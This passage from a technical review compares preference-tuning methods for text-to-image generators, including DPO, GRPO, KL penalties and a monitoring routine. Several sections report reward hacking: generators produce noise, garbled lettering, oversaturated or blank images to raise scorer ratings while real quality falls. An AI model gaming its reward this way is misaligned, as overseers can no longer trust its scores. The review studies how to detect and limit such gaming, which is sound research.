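The much larger gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.250 to 0.813, is harder to interpret. Xu, Li and colleagues state that both methods started from a generator already trained on the winners, which scored 0.642. If so, Diffusion-DPO undid most of the improvement from that training and ended with exactly the same average score as the released Diffusion-DPO version, which seems an odd coincidence. The two methods may instead have started from different generators.

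One control also casts doubt on how much the location of the weights matters. When the researchers shuffled ToPO's weights so that they fell in random places, the method kept nearly half of its gain over uniform weights on PickScore and over 90% on HPSv2. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences are uncertain. In a separate test, words for colour, shape and texture received 26% to 40% more weight than other words in prompts about those attributes. Words for number and position received no extra weight, although generators are worst at following these instructions.

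### How "reward-free" direct tuning is

In Diffusion-DPO, the raters' preferences serve as the reward, and the generator learns any bias in them directly, without a separate reward network. Yang, Kim and colleagues tuned a generator on all of Pick-a-Pic and tested it on three prompts: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". Three of the researchers labelled 200 images for each prompt, and the share of harmful images, mostly meaning nudity or vulgarity, was at least 30% higher than before tuning. Many of Pick-a-Pic's users had asked for sexual pictures, and the generator had evidently learned to make them even when the prompt didn't ask for them. After tuning on FiFA's selection, which excludes prompts requesting sexual pictures, the share of harmful images was lower than in the untuned generator.

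Many direct methods still use reward models. FiFA selects its pairs with PickScore, RankDPO labels its pairs with five scorers, and one of D3PO's tests took its preferences from the LAION predictor. Generators tuned this way can inherit the scorers' errors. Labelling pairs with a scorer also discards some information, because the loss does not depend on the size of the score difference unless the method adds weights, as RankDPO does.

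The tuned generator can also score images, and this score is called the implicit reward. Kang and colleagues took 5,000 held-out pairs from Pick-a-Pic and counted how often the preferred image had the higher implicit reward. For the released version of Diffusion-DPO, it did in 48.3% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Diffusion-KTO and a generator trained only on preferred images both reached 50.7%. With Kang and colleagues' changes, Diffusion-DPO reached 60.1%.

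For comparison, ImageReward, which was trained on other data, picked the winner in 61.1% of Pick-a-Pic's pairs in Ma and colleagues' tests. PickScore, which was trained on Pick-a-Pic, reached 70.5%. The implicit scorer from direct tuning generalises no better than ImageReward, and usually much worse. The sets of pairs are not identical, but these figures give little support to the claim that direct tuning avoids the poor generalisation of reward models.

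Part of the weakness may come from the measurement. The implicit reward at a given noise level depends on the random noise, which can hide a small true difference between two images. Averaging over many noise levels and draws would be a fairer test. The generator can also improve without a good implicit reward. For example, a general shift towards sharper or more colourful pictures would raise its scores on most prompts but would not help it predict which of two sharp, colourful pictures a person prefers.

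The gap also appears in language models, where the likelihood of an answer can be computed exactly, without random noise. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well scorers generalise across people's differing preferences. The implicit reward of a directly tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right on 55.4% of pairs, while four separate reward models of about the same size were right on 61.9% to 70.0%. These models learned from different data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the method.

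## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

An audit tests a reward model on images that already exist. Training then produces new images and favours those that score well, including kinds the audit never covered. *Reward hacking*, also called overoptimisation, occurs when the reward score rises while the images get worse by human judgement.

Black and colleagues found reward hacking in several of their DDPO experiments. When they rewarded large image files, the generator produced noise, which compresses worse than any real picture. In another run, a vision-language model scored how well images matched prompts that specified a number of animals. Asked for six turtles, the tuned generator drew eight and wrote "sixx ttutttas" above them. Apparently the writing raised the score, and rough lettering was easier to learn than counting. Both failures are obvious from the images. The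 falling LAION aesthetic score for the wolf prompt, mentioned earlier, is a subtler sign of reward hacking.

### Choosing what to watch

A second scorer can reveal reward hacking, but only if it differs enough from the one used for tuning. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator only on CLIP's similarity between image and prompt, and tracked three other scores. ICT and HP come from their earlier work, and HPS belongs to the same family as HPSv2. The table shows how each score changed from the untuned generator.

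| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the reward) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, CLIP rises with no apparent loss in HPS or HP. Both then fall while CLIP keeps rising. ICT does not reveal this problem, probably because its training targets were derived from CLIP similarities.

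Scorers trained on human preferences can miss the same faults. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO. (This is not the Wang who led the work on reward backpropagation.) The images became oversaturated, and the generator's score for following prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Yet its average ImageReward score rose from 1.27 to 1.34, and its PickScore and an aesthetic score also rose. Someone watching only those three scores would have missed the problem, which a check on prompt-following would have shown.

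Averages can also hide failures on individual prompts, so Ba and colleagues count the share of prompts on which every scorer rates the tuned generator's image above the original generator's, and the share on which every scorer rates it below. After tuning on HPS alone, HPS scored the new image higher on 88.3% of test prompts, but all four scorers did so on only 8.0%, compared with the 6.25% expected if each scorer picked an image independently at random.

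### How different rewards go wrong

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the failures that different rewards cause. They tuned Janus-Pro, which builds an image token by token instead of by removing noise, for about 3,000 steps with each reward. The individual rewards were HPSv2; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The last run combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

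| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, aesthetics | object and prompt match | vivid, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | detector | preference, aesthetics, technical quality | plain scenes with the object in the centre |
| ORM | ORM | preference, aesthetics, technical quality | plain scenes with the object in the centre |
| HPSv2 and detector | both, moderately | no sharp fall | colours still oversaturated |

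With HPSv2 alone, the measurements collapsed shortly after step 1,200. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise in any of the runs.

All four generators also came to produce the same kind of fault, which Hong and colleagues call structural artifacts. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, limbs appeared twice, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented this, the team collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt and had one clean image and one with artifacts. The team then checked which image each scorer rated higher.

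| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Artifact reward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The scorers fail in different ways. HPSv2 scores the flawed image higher almost as often as the clean one. The detector and ORM usually score the clean image higher when their scores differ, but they give most pairs equal scores, and a tie provides no training signal against the flaw. ImageReward does best among the existing scorers. With ties counted as half, it is right 68% of the time and UnifiedReward 65%, but that gap is too small to be meaningful with 202 pairs. The scorer that the common account singles out as biased is better than HPSv2 at detecting malformed objects.

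The artifact reward in the last row is Hong and colleagues' remedy. They ask Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of "no":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

A program improves the wording of the question over several rounds, without further training of the model. It collects labelled images that the model judged wrongly, has a language model criticise and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that work best. About 200 labelled images were enough. The final question names faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If those labelled images overlap with the 202 test pairs, the reward's 80% accuracy is somewhat inflated.

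The team then added this reward to each run. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting images from 0 to 1 on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge. "With" and "without" refer to the artifact reward.

| Training reward | 1B model, without | 1B model, with | 7B model, without | 7B model, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
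| Detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPSv2 and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Realism improved in every case, but aesthetic ratings fell in the runs with HPSv2, for example from 0.65 to 0.58 for the 7B model. The table also gives some evidence that hacking is not universal. All the tuned versions of the small model were more realistic than the untuned one, even without the artifact reward. For the large model, HPSv2 and the detector each made realism worse. A weak generator may have so much room for improvement that a flawed reward still helps overall, whereas a stronger one starts with more realism to lose.

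GPT-4o gave these ratings, so they don't show how much people would notice. The artifact reward is also a learned score. It scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and long training could exploit those mistakes as well.

### Combining rewards

Adding several rewards together only partly limits reward hacking, even though an image that exploits one scorer should lose points with another. Hong and colleagues' combined run was steadier than their run with HPSv2 alone, but it still mostly optimised HPSv2, and the colours stayed unrealistic. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, tuning with HPSv2 alone lowered the prompt-following score to 58.8. Adding CLIP raised it to 61.8, only half a point above the generator's score before tuning.

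When a generator is tuned on the sum of several rewards, the sum can rise even if one of the rewards falls. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and text accuracy together. Text accuracy reached 0.91, as high as when they tuned on it alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untuned generator's 21.70.

Changing the weights may not fix this. When Ba and colleagues gave CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP equal weight, HPS scored the tuned image higher for 83% of prompts, while the other three did so for only 47% to 52%. When ICT and HP had four times the weight of the other two, the HPS figure was still 80%. HPS was apparently the easiest score to raise. No weighting can correct a fault that none of the scores reflect, such as a duplicated limb.

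Ba and colleagues propose separate targets for each prompt:

1. Generate 50 images for the prompt and score each with all the reward models.
2. Keep the images that no other image beats or equals on every score. These form the *Pareto frontier*, on which improving one score means giving up some of another.
3. During training, move the scores of worse images towards the nearest points on this frontier.
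4. Have GPT-4o look for early signs of hacking. If it finds them, drop the reward responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
5. Continue with the remaining rewards, now using the best new images as targets.

The method improved all four scores on 17.1% of prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the method's images to those from the untuned generator 76% of the time and to those from one weighted sum 80% of the time. The annotators' preferences are more persuasive than the scores, because the two rewards left after step 4 were the team's own. The accuracy figures used to classify those two as "strong" are based partly on data labelled on the assumption that detailed images are better.

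### When tiny score differences drive training

Wang and colleagues argue that Flow-GRPO encourages reward hacking by dividing each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their mean is 0.3015 and their standard deviation is 0.0011, so their normalised advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages. A slightly higher score for saturated colours can therefore affect the generator's training as much as a large difference in quality, which they call an "illusory advantage".

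In one set of experiments, HPSv2's scores varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and HPSv2 failed sooner. Image quality collapsed around step 160 while the HPSv2 score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. For each prompt the generator makes eight images, and a multimodal model called UnifiedReward-Think picks the better image in each of the 28 possible pairs. An image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. The next table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev. UniGenBench is the team's own test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet specific requirements from 600 prompts. Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of a sample of 400 checks.

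| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure, and its sample images kept FLUX's original style. But the explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO normalises the win rates in the same way. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 even if the differences between the images are trivial.

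Ranking limits the effect of outliers. If the four scores were 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.320, the best image would have an advantage of 1.73 with scores and 1.34 with win rates. An image that scores highly because of a flaw in the scorer may well be such an outlier, which could be why converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates visibly reduced the drift towards dark images. However, the conversion added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while switching to direct comparisons added another 5.1. Most of the gain in following prompts therefore seems to come from a better judge.

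It is also unclear how often the problem occurs in practice, because Flow-GRPO's published code uses the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that were 0.01, the advantages in the first example would be only −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15.

Comparing images takes longer than scoring them. With eight images per prompt, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with 16 images it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The method tolerates random mistakes fairly well. Reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9. A consistent bias would be more harmful, because if the judge always preferred the darker image, the darkest one would win every comparison.

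### Whether the KL penalty is more than early stopping

The KL penalty is the standard defence against reward hacking, but Black and colleagues left it out of DDPO. They cited a study of language models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that the penalty worked about as well as stopping training early. So they looked through their saved checkpoints and chose the last one before the images became noticeably worse.

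In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Flow-GRPO, the two were not equivalent for images. Runs with the penalty reached different combinations of reward and quality from runs without it, rather than the same combinations more slowly. The table shows three tasks for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with quality measured on the separate DrawBench prompts. DeQA is a model that rates technical quality, such as distortion and lost texture.

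| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Writing text | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Writing text | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The runs with and without the penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but image quality collapsed only in the run without it. In Liu and colleagues' learning curves, the penalised run rises more slowly at first and then catches up. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping. That seems right for these tasks, though the table compares only the finished runs. A stricter test would also measure the unpenalised generator's image quality when it first reached 0.95.

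A likely reason is that GenEval's reward depends only on the objects and colours that the detector finds, so many different pictures, including ugly ones, can get the full reward. The penalty counts against every change, so training keeps the changes that raise the reward and avoids the rest. Early stopping limits the total change but does not separate useful changes from useless ones.

With PickScore as the reward, training without the penalty preserved image quality but reduced variety. Different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures in a single style. The formula for the best distribution p\* predicts this, because all the probability goes to the highest-scoring image as β approaches zero. The scores in the table don't reveal this collapse because none of them measures variety.

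The penalty slows training, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowered Flow-GRPO's PickScore from 22.82 to 21.84 and its text accuracy from 0.91 to 0.80. They trained for 1,000 iterations, which may have been too few for the slower, penalised runs to catch up. They also found the strength of the penalty, β, hard to set, since a large value held back learning and a small one failed to prevent hacking.

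### Rewarding resemblance to good images

Another approach is to keep correcting the reward while the generator trains. Mao and colleagues used Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, to make eight reference images per prompt as examples of what the tuned generator should produce. In the first version of their method, PickScore supplies the reward. When the tuned generator's images score higher on average than the references, the team treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to rate the references higher again.

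The new method's final PickScore on the original scorer was 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but people preferred the new method's images for quality in 70% of comparisons. Some of the scorer's bias remained. The images looked more attractive than the untuned generator's but had somewhat lower technical quality.

The second version uses DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions or ratings, instead of a preference model. DINOv2 stays frozen, and a small classifier on top of it learns to tell reference images from generated ones. The classifier scores both the whole image and randomly chosen patches, and its output is the reward. It is updated ten times for every update of the generator, so the generator can't exploit the same weakness in it for long.

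Twelve evaluators compared images for 100 prompts in each setting. They preferred the adversarial version to the untuned generator for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and to Flow-GRPO with PickScore for quality 93.5% of the time. The advantage over a well-tuned Flow-GRPO would probably be smaller, because the baseline tested here seems to have had no KL penalty. A fairer comparison is with a generator tuned on a fixed reward that measured similarity to the reference images using the same DINO features. Evaluators preferred the adversarial version to that generator for quality 66.3% of the time.

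This approach does not train for a specific goal, so text accuracy rose only from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, far less than when those tests serve as the reward. It also needs good reference images, although 200 gave about the same similarity to the references as the full set. The reward measures resemblance to Qwen-Image's pictures, so the generator can inherit their biases. With anime pictures as references instead, the generator learned to draw anime.

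### Using the generator's own errors as the reward

Two recent methods need no preference data, reference images or second network. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) add noise to an image that the generator has just made and measure how accurately the generator predicts that noise. With e(c) for the average squared error given the prompt c, the reward is

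$$R=-\log e(c)$$

The SOLACE method treats a small error as high confidence. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67. Forty people gave about 3,600 judgements and generally favoured the tuned generator for both realism and prompt match. Human preference scores barely changed, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that confidence is only weakly related to what people like.

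The reward is easy to exploit because noise is simplest to predict in a blank image. When Kim and Cho trained on more than 60% of the denoising steps, the generator collapsed to producing textureless images. They avoided this by training only on the later steps.

*CANDOR*, which followed SOLACE, examines that weakness more closely. Among images for the same prompt, confidence had a correlation of about −0.75 with complexity, measured by the size of the compressed file. It ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 48% of the time on GenEval and 51% on text, no better than chance. The paper's alternative compares the error with the prompt to the error with an empty prompt, written ∅:

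$$D=\log e(\varnothing)-\log e(c)$$

In an invented example, a plain grey picture has a noise-prediction error of 0.10 both with and without the prompt, while a detailed picture has an error of 0.30 with the prompt and 0.36 without. SOLACE's reward is higher for the grey picture (2.3) than for the detailed one (1.2). D is 0 for the grey picture and log(0.36/0.30), or 0.18, for the detailed one, because the prompt helped to predict the noise only in the detailed picture. On real images, D ranked the better image first in 60% of GenEval pairs and 63% of text pairs.

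With D as the only reward, text accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.70, GenEval from 0.69 to 0.71, and the average ImageReward score from 0.91 to 1.09. Increasing guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow prompts more strictly, raised the untuned generator's text accuracy to 0.64 at most. In the same tests, the published SOLACE generator showed almost no gain, which contradicts Kim and Cho's own results. When *CANDOR* retrained a generator on plain confidence with its own settings, GenEval fell to 0.47 and the average image file shrank from 334 to 213 kilobytes.

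A generator could in principle hack the reward, raising D by getting worse at predicting noise without a prompt. The team checked for this on a fixed set of images and found that those predictions had improved slightly. D is still a weak signal that can't be aimed at a particular goal, and each reward takes two predictions per noise sample. The tests also cover only one base model, and automatic scorers made all the quality measurements. D may work best alongside other rewards. After Flow-GRPO had tuned a generator on PickScore, further training with D raised ImageReward from 1.31 to 1.36 without lowering PickScore.

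### A monitoring routine

The following routine suits any of the reward-based methods, and most of it also works for direct preference tuning.

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred varied prompts and fix the starting noise for each. Save the untuned generator's images for later comparison.

2. Pick at least three measures that training won't use: a preference scorer with a different origin from the reward, a test of prompt match, and a check for malformed objects. Try each on a small set of labelled pairs first. A detector that ties on 143 of 202 pairs can't serve as an alarm for artifacts.

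3. Run the measures every 50 steps or so at the start. In the experiments above, serious damage appeared around step 160 in one case and between steps 200 and 300 in another. Record how many prompts got better or worse on every measure, as well as the averages.

4. Make several images per prompt from different starting noise and measure how much they differ. This can reveal a collapse in variety that leaves the quality scores untouched.

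5. Score a fixed set of good reference images with the training reward. If the generator's images start to score higher than these, look closely at what has changed. The generator may really have become better, but Mao and colleagues found this a useful trigger for correcting the scorer.

6. Log the spread of scores within each group. To estimate the scorer's noise, score the same image again after a tiny crop or a change in compression. Where the spread is no larger than that noise, skip the group or reduce its weight.

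7. Include prompts that mention people without describing them, and check whether their apparent race, gender or amount of clothing drifts, as in the noise-optimisation experiments described earlier.

8. Look at the images. A vision-language model can do this often and cheaply: GPT-4o agreed with experts on 90.5% of 200 cases in Ba and colleagues' test, at about 1.5 cents per check. At larger intervals, have people compare the newest images with older ones without knowing which is which. With 300 independent comparisons, a 53% win rate settles nothing.

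9. If the reward rises while two of the other measures fall, return to the last good checkpoint and change something before continuing, such as the KL penalty or the scorer. If one of the monitoring measures becomes part of the reward, find a new one to replace it, because training will now push that score up whether or not the images improve.

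## Comparing the methods on prompts they were not trained on

Monitoring a single run can show whether one generator improved, but finding out which method generalises better requires at least two runs that differ only in the method, both tested on prompts that neither run used in training. Few published comparisons come close to meeting these conditions.

### What to hold fixed

Both training runs should start from the same generator, because the same data can help a weak generator and harm a strong one. For example, training on Pick-a-Pic's winners helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lowered SDXL's scores. The runs should also use the same training prompts. Cai and colleagues contrast DDPO with Diffusion-DPO, but the two were trained on different prompts.

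Matching both the number of images and the amount of compute is harder, because Diffusion-DPO makes no images while it trains, whereas GRPO makes new ones in every round. Researchers can match one and report the other.

Both runs should also use preferences from the same source. If people label the pairs for one run and PickScore supplies the reward for the other, the result may depend on which source is better.

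Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, because the settings used to generate the test images can change the scores considerably. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average ImageReward score of −0.54 for untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DrawBench. Liu and colleagues report 0.87 for the same generator and prompts, probably because they used a different sampler or guidance setting. The gap of 1.41 is more than three times the largest gain from tuning in either paper.

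### Why the training reward is a poor judge

Suppose a scorer's rating of an image is the sum of its true quality q, as people would judge it, and the scorer's own error e. Tuning then changes the average score by

$$\Delta r=\Delta q+\Delta e$$

A generator tuned on this scorer can raise its score by increasing either term, while tuning on something else has no particular tendency to increase e. Judging with the training scorer therefore favours the generator tuned on it.

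As in monitoring, a second scorer helps only if its errors differ from the first scorer's. In an invented example, generator A was tuned on a scorer and generator B directly on human choices. Quality rose by 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, while the scorer's error rose by 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Judge | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The training scorer | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A scorer that shares 60% of its error | 0.50 | 0.46 |
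| A scorer with unrelated errors | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The related scorer still ranks A first, although it was not used in the training. Two scorers trained on the same ratings are likely to be related in this way.

The bias can also favour direct tuning. PickScore and most versions of Diffusion-DPO are trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic, so judging with PickScore gives Diffusion-DPO an advantage over a generator tuned on ImageReward.

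Liu and colleagues suspect that such an overlap kept their quality measures high when they tuned on PickScore without a KL penalty. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* avoids the most direct form of the problem by training on HPSv3 and testing with five other measures. All five improved, including UnifiedReward (from 2.10 to 2.32) and the technical quality score DeQA (from 3.35 to 3.56). But people should make the final judgement, because scorers with different training data can still share a bias, such as the one toward attractive faces.

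### DPO and GRPO on the same generator

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, ran the most controlled comparison so far. They tuned Janus-Pro on about 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, which tests whether a generator gets colours, shapes, textures and relations between objects right.

For DPO, the generator made four images per prompt in advance. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst became the preference pair. For GRPO, the current generator made four new images per prompt during training, and the same reward model scored them. Total computing time was similar, at 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 for GRPO with the scorer HPS.

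Tong and colleagues repeated this with several rewards, including the benchmark's own evaluation tools, then tested the generators on T2I-CompBench (in domain) and GenEval (out of domain).

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
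| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| ORM | 53.11 | 55.10 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

DPO scored higher than GRPO on in-domain prompts with every reward, by 5.0 points on average. GRPO scored higher on GenEval with all four rewards tested there, by 1.25 points on average. The paper reports these average leads as 11.53% and 1.14%, but it mixes relative percentages with percentage points, so this report uses averages from the paper's table.

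DPO left the generator slightly worse on GenEval than before tuning when the reward was HPS or ImageReward, but two points better when it was UnifiedReward. DPO's GenEval scores vary by 2.72 points depending on the reward, more than twice the average gap between the two methods.

The GenEval differences are also small compared with chance variation. If each of the 553 prompts gets four images, a score near 78% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The table gives one value for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

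The separate skills differ more clearly. These are averages over the four rewards:

| GenEval skill | Untuned | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Position | 76.3 | 80.2 | 72.2 |
| Giving each object its own colour | 63.5 | 63.9 | 70.1 |

DPO improved the use of colour considerably but made counting and positioning worse. One possible reason is that DPO changed the generator more than GRPO did. DPO gained 16.7 points in domain, compared with 11.7 for GRPO, and colour was one of the skills it improved most there. A generator that specialises further in its training task may lose more elsewhere, whichever method tuned it. Comparing the two methods at the point where their in-domain gains are equal would test this.

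### More prompts, more images, more rounds

Tong and colleagues also varied the amount of training, always with HPS as the reward. For the runs with more prompts, GPT-4o wrote the additional ones in the same style as the originals. In the runs with extra rounds, both methods updated their reference model after each round, and DPO also used new pairs.

| Setting | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
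|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| Twice the prompts | 50.67 | 54.12 | 80.28 | 78.88 |
| Three times the prompts | 51.11 | 54.30 | 78.21 | 79.25 |
| 16 images per prompt | 51.99 | 52.85 | 78.50 | 75.30 |
| Three extra rounds | 51.45 | 55.28 | 78.21 | 77.45 |

With three times as many prompts, DPO overtakes GRPO on GenEval and leads by about a point. GRPO therefore does not always do better on new prompts. Its earlier advantage may have been partly due to the small number of pairs, or to chance.

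More images per prompt helped DPO only up to a point. Its GenEval score was about 79.2 with eight images, judging by the percentage in the paper's text (the table repeats the in-domain score by mistake), but fell to 75.3 with 16. The best and worst of 16 images are more extreme than those of four, so pairs made from them may reflect the scorer's quirks more strongly.

The extra rounds made DPO partly on-policy, because each round used new images from the updated generator. DPO still scored 0.6 to 1.7 points below GRPO on GenEval after each extra round. Using old images may therefore not fully explain the gap, though differences this size could also be noise.

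### What the comparison leaves open

Both methods depended on a reward model, so these results do not compare training with and without one. The following table separates two questions that are easy to confuse when going only by the names DPO and GRPO.

| Source of the labels | Images made in advance | New images during training |
|---|---|---|
| People | Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | D3PO with human raters |
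| A scorer | RankDPO; DPO on Janus-Pro | DDPO; GRPO; online DPO |

Tong and colleagues compared two methods in the bottom row. The methods differ in whether training is off-policy or on-policy, and in whether it uses all four scores or only the best and worst image. Measuring the effect of the reward model would require comparing methods from different rows. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) likewise describes DPO and GRPO as the offline and online forms of one family of preference methods.

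Janus-Pro generates images as sequences of tokens, so their likelihoods can be computed exactly, as for text, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to estimate them. Exact likelihoods may favour DPO, so its in-domain lead may not carry over to diffusion models.

The test prompts also limit the conclusions. GenEval's prompts are short and begin with "a photo of", and T2I-CompBench's also follow set patterns. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) criticises both benchmarks for short, formulaic prompts that don't reflect what users write. The experiment therefore tests whether training on fairly varied prompts carries over to simpler ones, whereas the claim about small vocabularies is about going from simple prompts to complex ones.

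Tong and colleagues also had the reward models choose the best of four images for each GenEval prompt, without tuning the generator. This scored 82.14 with HPS, 82.41 with ImageReward and 84.49 with UnifiedReward, all higher than any tuned generator in the tables. ImageReward evidently could recognise better images for these prompts, but only some of that ability carried over to the generator through training. Selection takes more computation with each use, because the generator has to make four images each time.

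UnifiedReward also came first, ImageReward second and HPS third, whether they were used for selection, GRPO or DPO. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models that generalise better produce generators that generalise better. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak because there were only three reward models and the gaps between HPS and ImageReward were less than half a point.

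### Other head-to-head tests

Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with DPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each method got the same number of images per prompt, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of them. In the offline version, the untuned generator made all the images. In the online version, an updated copy replaced it every 40 steps.

Flow-GRPO did best by a wide margin on both tasks, PickScore and GenEval. Online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. Liu and colleagues tuned β for online DPO and found that training could collapse if β was too small, so a careless choice of β alone doesn't explain why it came second.

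This is the reverse of the in-domain result on Janus-Pro. The exact likelihood or the group size may explain the difference. Flow-GRPO compared 24 images per prompt, while Tong and colleagues used four, which gives a much noisier group average. The test also measured the same kind of score that supplied the reward, so it shows which method optimises a scorer better, not which one people would prefer.

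Training on new images also helps when the loss stays the same. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with online and offline DPO and counted how often the tuned model's images beat the original model's on five automatic measures. Online DPO had the higher win rate on all five, averaging 74.9% compared with 65.1% for offline DPO. PRDP's experiment with old and new images also favoured new ones. Some of the advantage credited to reward-based methods may therefore come from training on the generator's current mistakes, which direct tuning can also do if a person or program labels the new images.

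Ordinary training on the preferred images, by contrast, reached an average of 71.4% with Pick-a-Pic's winners but only 50.9% with the generator's own images. The paper explains that Pick-a-Pic's winners were generally better than the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced in a few steps. This fits the earlier pattern with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

People have judged images from both routes on free-form prompts, but mostly against images from the untuned generator. They preferred ReFL's images on real users' prompts, and they generally found Stable Diffusion 3's images more attractive after Diffusion-DPO. Either route can therefore work on open vocabulary, but we can't tell from these results which works better, because the generators, data and raters differed. No published human test seems to have compared the two routes on such prompts using the same starting generator and the same human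 preference pairs.

### Labelling prompts that nobody rated

The main argument that reward-based tuning should generalise better is that a reward model can label images for prompts that nobody rated, while a fixed set of pairs covers only the prompts already in it. This matters because, as Lamba and colleagues point out, human feedback is expensive and may not cover all the prompts and intentions that users have.

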